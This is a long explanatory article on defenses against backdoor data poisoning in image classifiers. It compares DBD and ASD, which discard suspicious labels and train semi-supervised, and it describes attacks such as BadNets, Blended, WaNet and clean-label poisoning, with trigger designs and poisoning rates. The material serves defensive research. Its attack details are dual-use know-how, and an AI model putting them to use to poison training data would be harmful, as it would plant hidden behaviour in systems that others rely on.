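# Backdoor defenses that discard suspicious training labels and train semi-supervised

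## Backdoor poisoning and the idea of discarding suspicious labels

A backdoor attack on an image classifier makes it give an answer chosen by the attacker (the target label) whenever a particular pattern (the trigger) appears in an image. The classifier works normally on all other images. An attacker can plant a backdoor without touching the classifier, by altering some of the images that someone else will train it on. This is called data poisoning, and it is a realistic threat because people who build classifiers often use training data from sources they cannot check.

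One family of defenses trains on the poisoned dataset but first splits its images into a trusted pool, which keeps its labels, and a suspicious pool, which loses them. It then trains on both pools with semi-supervised learning, which uses labeled and unlabeled samples together. *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2022) introduced the decoupling-based defense (DBD). *Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset* (Gao, Bai and colleagues, 2023) followed with the adaptively splitting defense (ASD).

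### One image, from poisoning to test time

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) described the first backdoor attack of this kind. Both defense papers run it on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. Suppose the attacker takes a photograph of a truck, paints a 2×2 square in the upper left corner, altering four of the image's 1,024 pixels, and changes the label from "truck" to "cat". They do the same to other randomly chosen photographs until 2,500 images, or 5% of the training set, have both the square and the label "cat", and then hand over the dataset. Each of these images is a poisoned sample, and the 5% is the poisoning rate.

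The victim trains on the poisoned dataset in the usual way, adjusting the network's weights to lower the loss, which measures how far its predictions are from the labels. The square is the only thing in the truck picture that suggests "cat", and it appears with that label in every poisoned sample. The network therefore learns to treat the square as strong evidence for "cat", alongside the ordinary features of cats. At test time, it labels a photograph of a ship "ship", but labels the same photograph "cat" if the square is added to the corner. When Huang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a common image network, on such a dataset, it classified 94.92% of ordinary test images correctly and assigned the target label to 100% of the triggered ones.

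The victim is unlikely to notice the backdoor from test scores. In a handwritten-digit experiment, Gu and colleagues found that the backdoored network's error on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a network trained without the backdoor. They also built a traffic-sign detector with a yellow square as the trigger, stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign, and photographed it. The detector classified the sign as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

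An attacker can also succeed with far fewer than 2,500 images. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) tried six attacks on CIFAR-10 at low poisoning rates, and four succeeded nearly 100% of the time at a rate of 0.5%, or 250 images. A defense that catches most of the poisoned images can therefore still fail.

### Dirty labels, clean labels and other triggers

BadNets is a dirty-label attack, which some papers call a "poison-label" attack. Its poisoned images have the wrong labels, so a person inspecting the dataset would see, for example, trucks labeled "cat". A clean-label attack alters only images that belong to the target class and leaves their correct labels unchanged.

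Stamping the square onto real cats does not work well. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) found that at 25% poisoning, only one target class gave an attack success above 50%. They argue that a network can already recognize a correctly labeled cat from its ordinary features, so it learns to rely on the trigger only weakly. Their attack therefore makes the cat pictures harder to recognize before adding the trigger. One version adds a small perturbation computed to raise another classifier's loss, and the other uses an image generator to blend the cat partway toward a different class. The network then relies more on the trigger, although the labels still look right to a person.

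The other attacks that recur in tests of these defenses differ mainly in what the trigger looks like:

- Blended, from *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017), mixes a faint pattern into the whole image. With mixing ratio $r$, image $x$ and pattern $t$, the poisoned image is $(1-r)x + rt$. The defense papers set $r$ to 0.1 and use a Hello Kitty picture as the pattern on CIFAR-10.
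- WaNet, from Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, adds nothing to the image. It bends the picture slightly along a fixed, smooth warping field, which people find hard to spot.
- The input-aware attack, from *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* (2020), uses a generator network to make a different trigger for each image, and a trigger made for one image does not work on another.
- The sample-specific attack, from *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (2020), also varies the trigger from image to image and keeps it invisible to the eye.
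- Refool, from Liu, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Reflection Backdoor*, overlays what looks like a reflection in a window pane.

### What each side can do, and how to keep score

DBD and ASD share a threat model in which the attacker may change the training set in any way but cannot alter the network's structure, loss function or training procedure. The defender controls all of training but does not know which samples are poisoned. Huang and colleagues assume that the defender has no verified clean images, while Gao and colleagues assume ten per class, which ASD uses to start its trusted pool.

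Several of the attacks were designed for a stronger attacker. Gu and colleagues assumed a dishonest contractor who does the training, and Nguyen and Tran also gave their attacker full control of it. The defense papers had to convert these attacks into altered datasets, which can change how they behave. WaNet has a "noise mode", which adds randomly warped images with correct labels so that the network responds only to the one chosen warp. On a 30-class subset of ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, Huang and colleagues found that this mode cut the attack's success rate from 96.22% to 31.72%, and they switched it off. Gao and colleagues list a noise rate of 0.2 for their ImageNet runs. Two papers that report results against WaNet may therefore have used rather different attacks.

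Two numbers measure the outcome. Write $C$ for the trained classifier, $G$ for the operation that adds the trigger, $y_t$ for the target label, and draw $(x, y)$ from clean test images with their true labels. Clean accuracy is the share of untriggered test images that the classifier gets right:

$$\text{clean accuracy} = \Pr\left[C(x) = y\right]$$

The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of triggered test images from other classes that the classifier assigns to the target label:

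$$\text{ASR} = \Pr\left[C(G(x)) = y_t \mid y \neq y_t\right]$$

The condition $y \neq y_t$ excludes images that already belong to the target class, since classifying a triggered cat as "cat" is no evidence of a backdoor. A defender wants both high clean accuracy and low ASR, because either is easy to achieve alone. For example, a classifier that never predicts "cat" has an ASR of zero.

### Taking away the label

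In a dirty-label attack, a poisoned sample might be a picture of a truck with a tiny square in the corner and the label "cat". The harm comes mostly from pairing the square with that label. If the defender deletes the label, the pairing is gone, and the model can still use the picture to learn what trucks look like.

Gao and colleagues write this as a single training objective. Let $\mathcal{D}_C$ be the trusted pool, $\mathcal{D}_P$ the images of the suspicious pool without their labels, and $\theta$ the network's weights:

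$$\min_\theta \; \sum_{(x,y) \in \mathcal{D}_C} \mathcal{L}_s(x, y; \theta) \; + \; \lambda \sum_{x \in \mathcal{D}_P} \mathcal{L}_u(x; \theta)$$

The first sum is a supervised loss, which pulls predictions toward the given labels. The second is an unsupervised loss, which ignores the given labels and is weighted by $\lambda$. Any semi-supervised method can supply the two losses, and DBD and ASD both use MixMatch by default. Such a method typically replaces the missing label with a guessed label, the model's current prediction for the image. These guessed labels are the scheme's weak point. If enough poisoned samples slip into the trusted pool for the model to learn the trigger, it will start guessing "cat" for the poisoned trucks in the suspicious pool as well, and training on those guesses will reinforce the backdoor.

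Trusting a poisoned image does much more harm than suspecting a clean one. The clean image only loses its correct label, while the poisoned image still trains the model to associate the trigger with the attacker's label. Huang and colleagues say they do not try to separate poisoned from clean samples accurately and only want as few poisoned samples as possible among those they trust. Both defenses end up trusting only half of the training set. At a 5% poisoning rate on CIFAR-10, that means discarding at least 22,500 correct labels to remove at most 2,500 bad ones. This is worthwhile only because semi-supervised learning can do well with far fewer labels than images.

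The argument is weaker for clean-label attacks, where the discarded label was correct. A competent model may well guess "cat" again for an image that shows a cat and contains the trigger. Even so, both papers report attack success rates below 1% against the label-consistent attack on CIFAR-10.

### Three choices behind every such defense

Gao and colleagues describe training-time defenses by how each defense initializes its two pools, updates them, and uses each one in training. They apply this scheme to DBD, their own ASD, and Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL), a 2021 method by Li and colleagues that handles suspicious samples quite differently.

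| Defense | Starting the pools | Updating the pools | Using the suspicious pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABL | Fast: the lowest-loss samples after a short first phase are suspicious | Never | Unlearning |
| DBD | Slow: a long phase of learning features without labels comes first | Every epoch | Training without labels |
| ASD | Fast: the trusted pool grows from seed images | Every epoch | Training without labels |

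(An epoch is one pass through the training data.) Gao and colleagues' version of the table has another column, for whether a method deliberately recovers hard clean samples, the unpoisoned images on which the current model still has high loss. Only ASD is marked "yes" in that column. The framework is useful, but it comes from the inventors of ASD, one of the three methods compared.

All three defenses use the loss to decide which samples are suspicious, but ABL flags samples with unusually *low* loss, while DBD and the early stages of ASD flag those with *high* loss. The two rules are compatible because they apply to different models. A model trained on poisoned data learns the trigger easily, so its loss on poisoned samples tends to drop early. When Li and colleagues trained a network normally on poisoned data, the loss on poisoned samples fell almost to zero within two epochs for six of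 nine attacks, much faster than the loss on clean samples. A model without the backdoor tends to have high loss on poisoned samples because their labels don't match their images. Turner and colleagues trained a classifier on 1,024 clean images and used it to score a training set in which 100 of 50,000 images were poisoned. The 300 or so images with the highest loss included about 20 poisoned ones, where chance would have given fewer than one.

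### Why not delete the samples, or unlearn them?

Deleting the suspicious samples outright would also break the pairing, and it is simpler. Li and colleagues tested this against a BadNets attack at a 10% poisoning rate, removing the most suspicious 20% of the training set and retraining from scratch. Clean accuracy rose slightly, from 85.43% to 86.02%, despite the lost data. ASR fell from 100% to 11.21%. Some of the backdoor remained, presumably because some poisoned samples were not removed. Giving the suspicious images random labels instead of deleting them worked less well, with an ASR of 30.23%.

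Huang and colleagues found that discarding half of the data reduced clean accuracy. They froze the part of the network that extracts features and trained only the final layers, first on all samples and then further on the trusted half alone. Against BadNets, the second step lowered ASR from 5.12% to 4.02% but also lowered clean accuracy from 82.34% to 78.94%. The full DBD, which brings the other half back as unlabeled images, reached 92.41% clean accuracy and 0.96% ASR. The recovered images account for only part of this 13-point gain in clean accuracy, because the full method also retrains the whole network.

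ABL goes further than deletion. For the first 20 epochs it holds the loss of each sample near a floor of 0.5 by reversing the training step whenever the loss drops below that value. Poisoned samples tend to break through the floor anyway, because the network learns them so quickly. ABL then isolates the 1% of samples with the lowest loss and, in the later phase, minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{rest}}\left[\ell\right] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{isolated}}\left[\ell\right]$$

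where $\ell$ is the ordinary loss. The minus sign does the unlearning: training now pushes the network *away* from the label "cat" on the isolated samples. Because they all share one trigger and one target label, a few hundred are enough to damage the association for the rest. Li and colleagues isolated only 1% of the data in a dataset that was 50% BadNets poison and still brought ASR down to 4.98%. Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10 the average ASR fell from 97.73% to 7.69%.

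ABL loses accuracy when its isolated set contains clean images, because it then trains the network away from correct answers. Gao and colleagues found that ABL's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 dropped to 84.1% under WaNet and 82.7% under Refool, against more than 93% for undefended networks, and they attribute the drop to clean samples in the isolated set. They were comparing ABL with their own method, but they tuned ABL separately for each attack and reported its best results. ABL needs a small set that is nearly all poisoned, whereas DBD and ASD need a large set that is nearly all clean and can tolerate mistaking many clean images for poisoned ones.

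## Finding wrong labels with features learned without labels

DBD has to build its trusted pool without any verified clean images, so it learns features from the images with all the labels removed, then restores the labels and checks which ones fit the features. A truck labeled "cat" should stand out because its features resemble those of other trucks.

### Where poisoned images end up

Huang and colleagues based this design on a comparison of two ways of training on the same images. They poisoned CIFAR-10 with BadNets and with the label-consistent attack. For each attack, they trained one ResNet-18 normally and another with self-supervised learning, which learns image features without labels. Features here are the numbers the network computes for an image just before its final classification step. The researchers plotted these features with t-SNE, which draws a two-dimensional map that places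 images with similar features close together.

The poisoned images formed a separate cluster after normal training, but after self-supervised training they lay close to images of their true class. The trucks with a square were then among the other trucks.

Wang, Karami and colleagues (2022), in *Training set cleansing of backdoor poisoning by self-supervised representation learning*, give a simple argument for why normal training makes so much of the trigger. Suppose a classifier computes a score $w_c \cdot x$ for each class $c$ and picks the class with the highest score. After training on the poisoned dataset, it gives every training image's label a score at least $m$ higher than any other class. For a truck $x$ with the trigger $\Delta$ added and the label "cat", this means

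$$(w_{\text{cat}} - w_{\text{truck}}) \cdot (x + \Delta) \geq m$$

If the classifier also recognizes the truck without the trigger by the same margin, then

$$(w_{\text{truck}} - w_{\text{cat}}) \cdot x \geq m$$

and adding the two lines gives

$$(w_{\text{cat}} - w_{\text{truck}}) \cdot \Delta \geq 2m$$

The trigger alone has to push the scores toward "cat" by at least twice the margin, so four pixels must outweigh everything that makes the picture look like a truck. The derivation covers only a linear classifier, but the same researchers report that deep networks show the effect too. The effect depends entirely on the wrong label, so if training ignores labels, nothing forces the network to react so strongly to a small trigger, and the triggered truck should keep nearly the same features as the original.

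The poisoned samples then look like ordinary labeling mistakes. If the attacker picks 2,500 images evenly across the ten classes, about 250 of the 5,000 trucks end up with the label "cat". A classifier that uses features that don't capture the square cannot distinguish these trucks from the other 4,750. Its best prediction for all of them is roughly 95% "truck" and 5% "cat", which gives the correct labels a low loss and the wrong ones a high loss.

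The t-SNE maps alone are weak evidence for this, since t-SNE plots can exaggerate clusters. Huang and colleagues also trained the self-supervised networks behind the maps for 1,000 epochs, ten times as long as in the defense itself. Their counts of poisoned samples that get through the filter, given below, are a better test.

### Stage 1: learning features with SimCLR

DBD splits the network into a backbone that computes features and a final layer that turns them into class probabilities. Stage 1 trains only the backbone, using all 50,000 images without their labels. The default training method is SimCLR, introduced in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020).

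SimCLR takes a batch of $N$ images and makes two altered copies, or views, of each one. It crops a random part of the image and resizes it, sometimes flips it, distorts the colors and applies a Gaussian blur. The backbone and a small extra network on top of it convert each of the $2N$ views into a list of numbers $z$. The training loss is low when the two views of one image have similar lists and the views of different images do not. For a view $i$ whose partner is $j$, it is

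$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp\left(\text{sim}(z_i, z_j)/\tau\right)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp\left(\text{sim}(z_i, z_k)/\tau\right)}$$

where sim is the cosine similarity, which measures how closely two lists point in the same direction, and $\tau$ is a "temperature" that controls how much differences in similarity matter. SimCLR averages this over all $2N$ views. The loss goes by the name NT-Xent, for normalized temperature-scaled cross-entropy, and it amounts to a guessing game. Huang and colleagues use batches of 512 images, so each view has one partner among 1,023 candidates. A network for which all views look equally similar has a loss of $\ln 1023$, or about 6.9, and the loss falls as the partner becomes easier to pick out.

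To do well, the network has to rely on properties that survive cropping, recoloring and blurring, such as the shape of a wheel or the texture of fur. Images of the same kind of object share many of these properties, so images of trucks end up near each other in feature space even though the loss never directly rewards this.

Huang and colleagues argue that the same alterations damage the trigger, but this probably matters less than the missing labels. A crop can cut off the corner that contains the BadNets square, and a blur can smear it. If the square survives in only one of the two views, it doesn't help match them. But cropping can't remove the trigger in the Blended attack, which spreads a faint Hello Kitty over the entire picture, or in WaNet, which warps all of it. DBD still filters out nearly all the poisoned samples from both attacks, so damage to the trigger cannot be the whole explanation.

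Huang and colleagues shortened stage 1 from 1,000 epochs to 100 to save computation, reasoning that the backbone only has to be free of the backdoor at this point and that stage 3 will train it further.

### Stage 2: scoring each label

DBD now freezes the backbone and trains the final layer for 10 epochs on all 50,000 images with their given labels, including the poisoned ones. It then keeps the labels for the 50% of images with the lowest loss and discards the other labels.

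The loss in this stage is symmetric cross-entropy (SCE), from Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Symmetric Cross Entropy for Robust Learning with Noisy Labels*. Let $p$ be the network's predicted distribution over classes and $q$ the given label, written as a distribution with 1 for the labeled class and 0 for every other class. Ordinary cross-entropy (CE) depends only on $p_y$, the probability that the network assigns to the given label $y$:

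$$\ell_{\text{CE}} = -\sum_k q_k \log p_k = -\log p_y$$

Reverse cross-entropy (RCE) swaps the two distributions. This puts the zeros of $q$ inside a logarithm, so Wang, Ma and colleagues replace $\log 0$ with a negative constant $A$, which gives

$$\ell_{\text{RCE}} = -\sum_k p_k \log q_k = -A(1 - p_y)$$

SCE is the sum of the two. Huang and colleagues print it without weights, but their experiments use 0.1 for cross-entropy and 1 for its reverse, the same weights that Wang, Ma and colleagues use on CIFAR-10:

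$$\ell_{\text{SCE}} = 0.1\,\ell_{\text{CE}} + \ell_{\text{RCE}}$$

For example, a network might assign probabilities of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.02 to the given labels of three samples. By these predictions, the first label is probably right, the second is uncertain and the third is almost certainly wrong. The losses below use $A = -4$, the value from Wang, Ma and colleagues' main comparison. The normalized columns rescale each loss so that the lowest of the three is 0 and the highest is 1.

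| Probability of the given label | CE | SCE | CE, normalized | SCE, normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.105 | 0.411 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 1.204 | 2.920 | 0.29 | 0.64 |
| 0.02 | 3.912 | 4.311 | 1 | 1 |

SCE moves the unsure sample from 0.29 to 0.64, away from the trusted end of the scale. Without the weights, the sum would put it at only 0.48. Changing the constant to $A = -6$, which the SCE paper uses in some other runs, has much less effect and puts the sample at 0.66.

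Huang and colleagues justify their choice of SCE with a similar comparison. They plot normalized losses for a BadNets attack at a 20% poisoning rate, and the gap between poisoned and clean samples is much wider with SCE than with CE. Some of the extra width is only a change of scale. Both losses rise whenever $p_y$ falls, so given the same predictions, they rank the samples in the same order and DBD would keep the same half.

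SCE can improve the split only by training the final layer to make different predictions. During training, each sample raises the score of its own label in proportion to the size of the loss's derivative with respect to that score. This size is $1 - p_y$ for cross-entropy and $(1 - p_y)(0.1 + 4p_y)$ for the weighted SCE with $A = -4$. Under cross-entropy, it is 0.98 for the sample with $p_y = 0.02$ and 0.70 for the unsure sample. Under SCE, it drops to 0.18 for the first sample and rises to 0.91 for the unsure one. The final layer therefore adapts less to labels to which it already assigns low probability, and their loss stays high.

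In DBD's own tests, switching from CE to SCE lowered the attack success rate after stage 2 alone from 12.19% to 6.24% against Blended, but only from 5.20% to 5.12% against BadNets.

Wang, Ma and colleagues designed the loss for accidental labeling errors, where its gains are clearer. With 40% of CIFAR-10 labels replaced at random, their network reached 85.34% accuracy, compared with 78.70% for cross-entropy. They also prove that random errors do not change which classifier minimizes the reverse term, as long as fewer than 90% of the labels are wrong in a ten-class problem. Summed over all ten possible labels, the reverse term equals $-9A$ whatever the network predicts, so random wrong labels shrink the differences in this term between classifiers without changing their ranking.

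A backdoor attacker's labels all name the same class and always accompany the trigger, so they are far from random. Wang, Ma and colleagues prove a second theorem, under stricter conditions, for errors that depend on the true class. Poisoned labels nearly fit this description if the features don't encode the trigger, because then about one truck in twenty is labeled "cat" and its features don't distinguish it from the other trucks. If the features do encode the trigger, the theorem no longer applies, and the final layer can learn the attacker's rule as easily as any other.

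### What the filter keeps and what it throws away

In the BadNets test on CIFAR-10, Huang and colleagues found 8 of the 2,500 poisoned images among the 25,000 samples whose labels DBD kept. A random half of the dataset would have contained about 1,250. The suspicious pool held the other 2,492 poisoned images and 22,508 clean ones, so DBD discarded 47% of the correct labels in the dataset.

Huang and colleagues ran two older filters on the same attacks. Both train a network normally on the poisoned dataset and look for anomalies in its features, because poisoned images cluster together after normal training. Spectral Signatures finds the main direction in which the features of a class vary and removes the images that stand out along it. Activation Clustering divides the features of each class into two clusters and treats one of them as poisoned.

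The table shows how many poisoned samples remain after each filter. Spectral Signatures appears twice because the user must choose how many images it removes.

| Attack | Poisoned at the start | DBD, keeps 25,000 | Spectral Signatures, keeps 42,500 | Spectral Signatures, keeps 35,000 | Activation Clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 2,500 | 8 | 1,801 | 1,186 | 0 of 42,500 |
| Blended | 2,500 | 6 | 2,421 | 2,067 | 0 of 37,786 |
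| WaNet | 2,500 | 38 | 2,500 | 2,400 | 5,000 of 45,546 |
| Label-consistent | 1,250 | 13 | 1,217 | 1,115 | 1,250 of 39,998 |

One cell must be wrong or come from a different setup, because Activation Clustering cannot leave 5,000 poisoned WaNet samples in a dataset that started with 2,500. Even so, Spectral Signatures left enough poisoned samples in every case for the backdoor to survive retraining, with attack success rates of at least 98%. Activation Clustering missed every poisoned sample in the label-consistent attack.

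Activation Clustering's perfect scores against BadNets and Blended are not very impressive, because it seems to have deleted the entire target class. It removed exactly 7,500 images, which is how many had the label "cat" if the attacker took all 2,500 images from other classes. Never seeing that label would also explain why a network trained on what was left of the BadNets dataset had an attack success rate of exactly 0% but a clean accuracy of only 85.90%, about nine points lower than without any defense.

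Wang, Karami and colleagues got much better results from Activation Clustering. With 1,000 poisoned images and the target class known in advance, it reduced BadNets' success rate to 3.2% at 94.49% clean accuracy, but it still failed against WaNet.

### How much of this is good ranking?

DBD discards far more images than the older filters, so the totals above make it look better than it is. Huang and colleagues also compared the methods when each picks the same number of suspicious images from the target class. Under BadNets, all of DBD's top 375 picks were poisoned, but only 70% of its top 2,250 were, compared with 81% for Spectral Signatures. Those 2,250 picks missed more than 900 poisoned images because clean cat images had higher loss. The missed images stay out of the trusted pool only because DBD discards half of the dataset. Against WaNet, DBD ranked images far better than Spectral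 Signatures did, with 97% of its top 2,250 picks poisoned, compared with 7%.

The label-consistent attack is unusual because its poisoned images really are cats. If their features lay close to those of other cats, as the t-SNE maps suggest, their labels would look correct and should pass the filter. Huang and colleagues propose that the attack's perturbations make the network represent the cats like various other classes, so self-supervised learning scatters them. The loss ranking supports this only weakly. Of the 2,250 cats with the highest loss, 33% were poisoned, compared with the 25% expected from random selection. Yet only 13 of the 1,250 poisoned cats ended up in the trusted pool.

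One possible reason is that DBD applies a single loss threshold to the whole dataset. The target label in these experiments is class 3, cats, which Wang, Ma and colleagues identify as one of the hardest classes in CIFAR-10. If most cat images have a high loss, DBD removes most of their labels, whether or not the images are poisoned. Counts of the labels removed from each class would show whether this is the reason. If it is, a clean-label attack on an easier class, such as cars, might get more poisoned samples past the filter.

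Discarding so many correct labels may still be worth it. Wang, Karami and colleagues built a filter that discards fewer of them. It uses SimCLR features to find an image's 2,500 nearest neighbors, which vote on its class, and removes the image if the vote contradicts its label. On a dataset with 1,000 BadNets images, the filter kept 89% of the clean images and only 32 (3.2%) of the poisoned ones, but a network trained on the remaining images still had an attack success rate of 68.9%. They reduced it to 4.2% only by relabeling the most confidently rejected images with the class their neighbors chose and returning them to the training set. The relabeled images teach the network to recognize a truck even when the trigger square is on it.

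### Choosing how many labels to keep

Huang and colleagues consider only one DBD setting critical: the filtering rate, which is the share of labels kept. They use 50% everywhere. When they varied it on CIFAR-10, the attack success rate stayed close to zero at every value they tried, and clean accuracy was still fairly high at 30%, which leaves only 15,000 images labeled. They warn that a very high rate would let poisoned samples back in and recreate the backdoor.

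A defender who doesn't know the poisoning rate can't tell how many labels are safe to keep. If 5% of the training data is poisoned, keeping more than 95% of the labels must admit some poison, and at 20% poison the limit drops to 80%. The real limits are lower because the ranking is imperfect. DBD keeps 50% by default, which leaves a wide margin in both cases, and Huang and colleagues report that it still prevents the backdoor at a 20% poisoning rate.

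Wang, Karami and colleagues found otherwise for an attack that adds a faint pattern to the whole image. DBD worked when 1,000 images were poisoned, but the attack's success rate approached 100% as that number grew. They suspect the cause is that DBD ranks the samples again after every epoch of stage 3. If a few poisoned samples get into the trusted pool, the network starts to learn the trigger, the loss on poisoned samples falls, and more of them enter the pool at the next ranking.

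### Swapping the parts

Huang and colleagues replaced SimCLR and SCE in the full defense to see how much the results depend on each. MoCo-V2, like SimCLR, compares views of the same image with views of different images. BYOL uses only views of the same image and trains one network to predict a second network's output for another view. Generalized cross-entropy (GCE) and active passive loss (APL) are alternatives to SCE for training with wrong labels. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then attack success rate, in percent.

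| Attack | SimCLR and SCE (default) | MoCo-V2 for SimCLR | BYOL for SimCLR | GCE for SCE | APL for SCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 92.41 / 0.96 | 93.01 / 1.21 | 91.98 / 0.82 | 92.93 / 0.88 | 92.95 / 1.00 |
| Blended | 92.18 / 1.73 | 92.42 / 0.24 | 91.38 / 0.51 | 93.06 / 1.27 | 92.65 / 0.78 |
| WaNet | 91.20 / 0.39 | 91.69 / 1.30 | 91.37 / 1.28 | 92.25 / 1.51 | 92.24 / 1.40 |
| Label-consistent | 91.45 / 0.34 | 91.46 / 0.19 | 90.09 / 0.17 | 91.05 / 0.15 | 91.08 / 0.14 |

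The variants perform about equally well, and the small differences between them are probably noise. The paper reports that Blended's success rate against the default version is 1.73%, while the page for the public code, SCLBD's *DBD*, lists 0.31%. That gap is about as large as any in the table.

The swaps don't show how much a loss designed for wrong labels contributes to the full defense. GCE and APL are both such losses, and Huang and colleagues tested plain cross-entropy only without the semi-supervised stage.

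### The assumption about the features

DBD works only if the features from stage 1 do not encode the trigger strongly. If they do, poisoned images from different classes end up close together, and the final layer can learn to classify all of them as "cat". Their loss is then low, so DBD keeps their labels.

Features learned without labels can still respond to a backdoor trigger. *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning* (Saha, Tejankar and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack that pastes a patch onto images of one category before self-supervised training. The researchers suggest that the network learns to detect the patch because it looks much the same in both views of an image, which makes the views easy to match. Huang and colleagues do not consider such attacks because, they write, the attacker must also control other parts of training. But the 2021 attack only adds altered images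 to the dataset, and *DEFUSE* (2026) lists later attacks that choose the trigger's position or frequency pattern more carefully.

Replacing SimCLR with MoCo-V2 or BYOL does not test the assumption, since both also train the network to match two views of an image. Saha and colleagues think a method without this matching step might not pick up the trigger. Wang, Karami and colleagues tried only one such method, an autoencoder, which learns by compressing and reconstructing images. Its features were much poorer. With them, the filter kept only 22% of the clean images, and clean accuracy fell to 51%.

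## Growing a trusted pool from a few clean images

ASD replaces DBD's long phase of learning without labels with a small set of correctly labeled images. The defender supplies ten per class, or 100 in all on CIFAR-10, and these seed images form the first trusted pool. The other 49,900 images start in the suspicious pool, without labels. The network trains on both pools for 120 epochs. Between epochs, ASD uses the network to score every label in the dataset and picks a new trusted pool.

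### From 100 labels to 25,000

The rule for picking the pool changes at epochs 60 and 90. Stage 1 handles each class separately. It ranks all the images labeled "cat" by their loss under the current network, using the same symmetric cross-entropy as DBD, and adds those with the lowest loss to the ten cat seeds. It does the same for the other nine classes. The number of additions rises by ten per class every five epochs, so if the first epoch is $T = 0$, the number of trusted labels in each class is

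$$10 + 10\left\lfloor \frac{T}{5} \right\rfloor$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. Stage 2 drops the quotas and trusts whichever half of the whole dataset has the lowest loss. Stage 3 also trusts half of the dataset but ranks the samples by a different measure, which Gao and colleagues call meta-split.

| Epochs | How ASD picks the pool | Trusted labels | Share of dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
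| 1–5 | Seeds only | 100 | 0.2% |
| 6–10 | Seeds and the 10 lowest-loss samples per class | 200 | 0.4% |
| 31–35 | Seeds and the 60 lowest-loss samples per class | 700 | 1.4% |
| 56–60 | Seeds and the 110 lowest-loss samples per class | 1,200 | 2.4% |
| 61–90 | Lowest-loss half of the dataset | 25,000 | 50% |
| 91–120 | Half of the dataset by meta-split | 25,000 | 50% |

The stage 1 figures may be slightly too high, because the published algorithm ranks the seeds along with everything else and could pick some of them twice.

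ASD guarantees the seeds a place in the pool until epoch 60, but it chooses all the other trusted samples again at every epoch. A poisoned sample that gets in at epoch 20 can therefore drop out at epoch 21, after the network has trained on its label only once.

The pool grows about twentyfold between epochs 60 and 61. By then the network has trained on all 50,000 images for 60 epochs, nearly all of them without labels, and ASD uses the network to judge the labels not yet used. On GTSRB, a collection of traffic-sign photographs, Gao and colleagues stop training at epoch 100, which shortens stage 3 from 30 epochs to ten.

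### Why the quotas come first and then go

Picking samples class by class is safe for a small pool but dangerous for a large one. Suppose an attacker poisons 20% of CIFAR-10 by adding the square to 10,000 images from the nine non-cat classes and labeling them "cat". Only 5,000 of the 15,000 images now labeled "cat" show cats. But stage 1 needs at most 110 of these labels beyond the seeds, so it can avoid the poison entirely if the network recognizes the most obvious 2.2% of the real cats.

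Without class quotas, a small pool can end up with almost no images of some classes. Early in training, the images with the lowest losses might nearly all be ships and cars. A network trained on that pool predicts "cat" less often, so its loss on real cat images rises and even fewer of them enter the next pool. When Gao and colleagues used dataset-wide selection in stage 1, clean accuracy collapsed, which they attributed to class imbalance.

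In stage 2 the pool is large enough for the quotas to cause trouble. A class-by-class rule could fill 25,000 places by taking the same share of every class or the same number from every class. At 20% poisoning, the difference matters:

| Rule for choosing 25,000 samples | "Cat" labels in the pool | Fewest poisoned samples possible |
|---|---|---|
| Half of each class | 7,500 | 2,500 |
| 2,500 from each class | 2,500 | 0 |
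| Lowest-loss half of the dataset | No fixed number | 0 |

Taking half of each class fails however well the network ranks the samples. Half of the images labelled cat is 7,500, but the dataset has only 5,000 real cats, so the selection must include poisoned images. This happens whenever poisoned samples outnumber clean ones in the target class. With ten equal classes and poison drawn only from the other nine, it happens once the poisoning rate exceeds 10%.

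Taking 2,500 images from each class can produce a clean pool, but only if half of the real cats have a lower loss than all 10,000 poisoned images. That condition is hard to meet because networks find cats difficult to classify. Selecting across the whole dataset avoids it. There are 40,000 clean samples for 25,000 places, so if the network is unsure about many of the cats, images of ships can fill those places instead.

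Gao and colleagues tried class-by-class selection in stage 2 and found that BadNets broke the defense at 20% poisoning. They kept the pool at its usual size but did not say whether they took the same share of each class or the same number of images from each. They may have taken equal numbers, as in stage 1, although equal shares would explain the failure more simply. With the default dataset-wide rule, ASD limited the attack success rate to 0.9% at the same poisoning rate, with 93.6% clean accuracy.

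The exact size of the pool seems to matter less. Gao and colleagues varied the share of trusted labels in stages 2 and 3 from 30% to 70%, and in every case clean accuracy stayed above 90% and attack success below 5%.

### Meta-split

Ranking by loss tends to reject hard images even when their labels are correct, and stage 2 does not fix this. A cat photographed from an odd angle can have nearly as high a loss as a truck labeled "cat", so a rule that rejects one tends to reject the other. The trusted pool then fills with images the network already handles well, and the network gets no correct labels for the images it could learn the most from.

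Meta-split separates these two kinds of high-loss image by testing how quickly a network can learn their labels. At every epoch of stage 3, ASD goes through the following steps:

1. Copy the current network. Gao and colleagues call the copy a virtual model.
2. Train the copy for one epoch on all 50,000 images with their given labels, including the poisoned ones. This is ordinary supervised training with cross-entropy, using stochastic gradient descent, a learning rate of 0.015 and batches of 128 images. It updates only the final layer and half of the layers that compute features.
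3. Measure how far the loss of each sample has fallen. If $\theta$ stands for the weights of the current network and $\theta'$ for those of the copy, the loss reduction is

$$r(x, y) = \ell_{\text{SCE}}(x, y; \theta) - \ell_{\text{SCE}}(x, y; \theta')$$

4. Trust the 25,000 samples with the *smallest* reduction, and throw the copy away.

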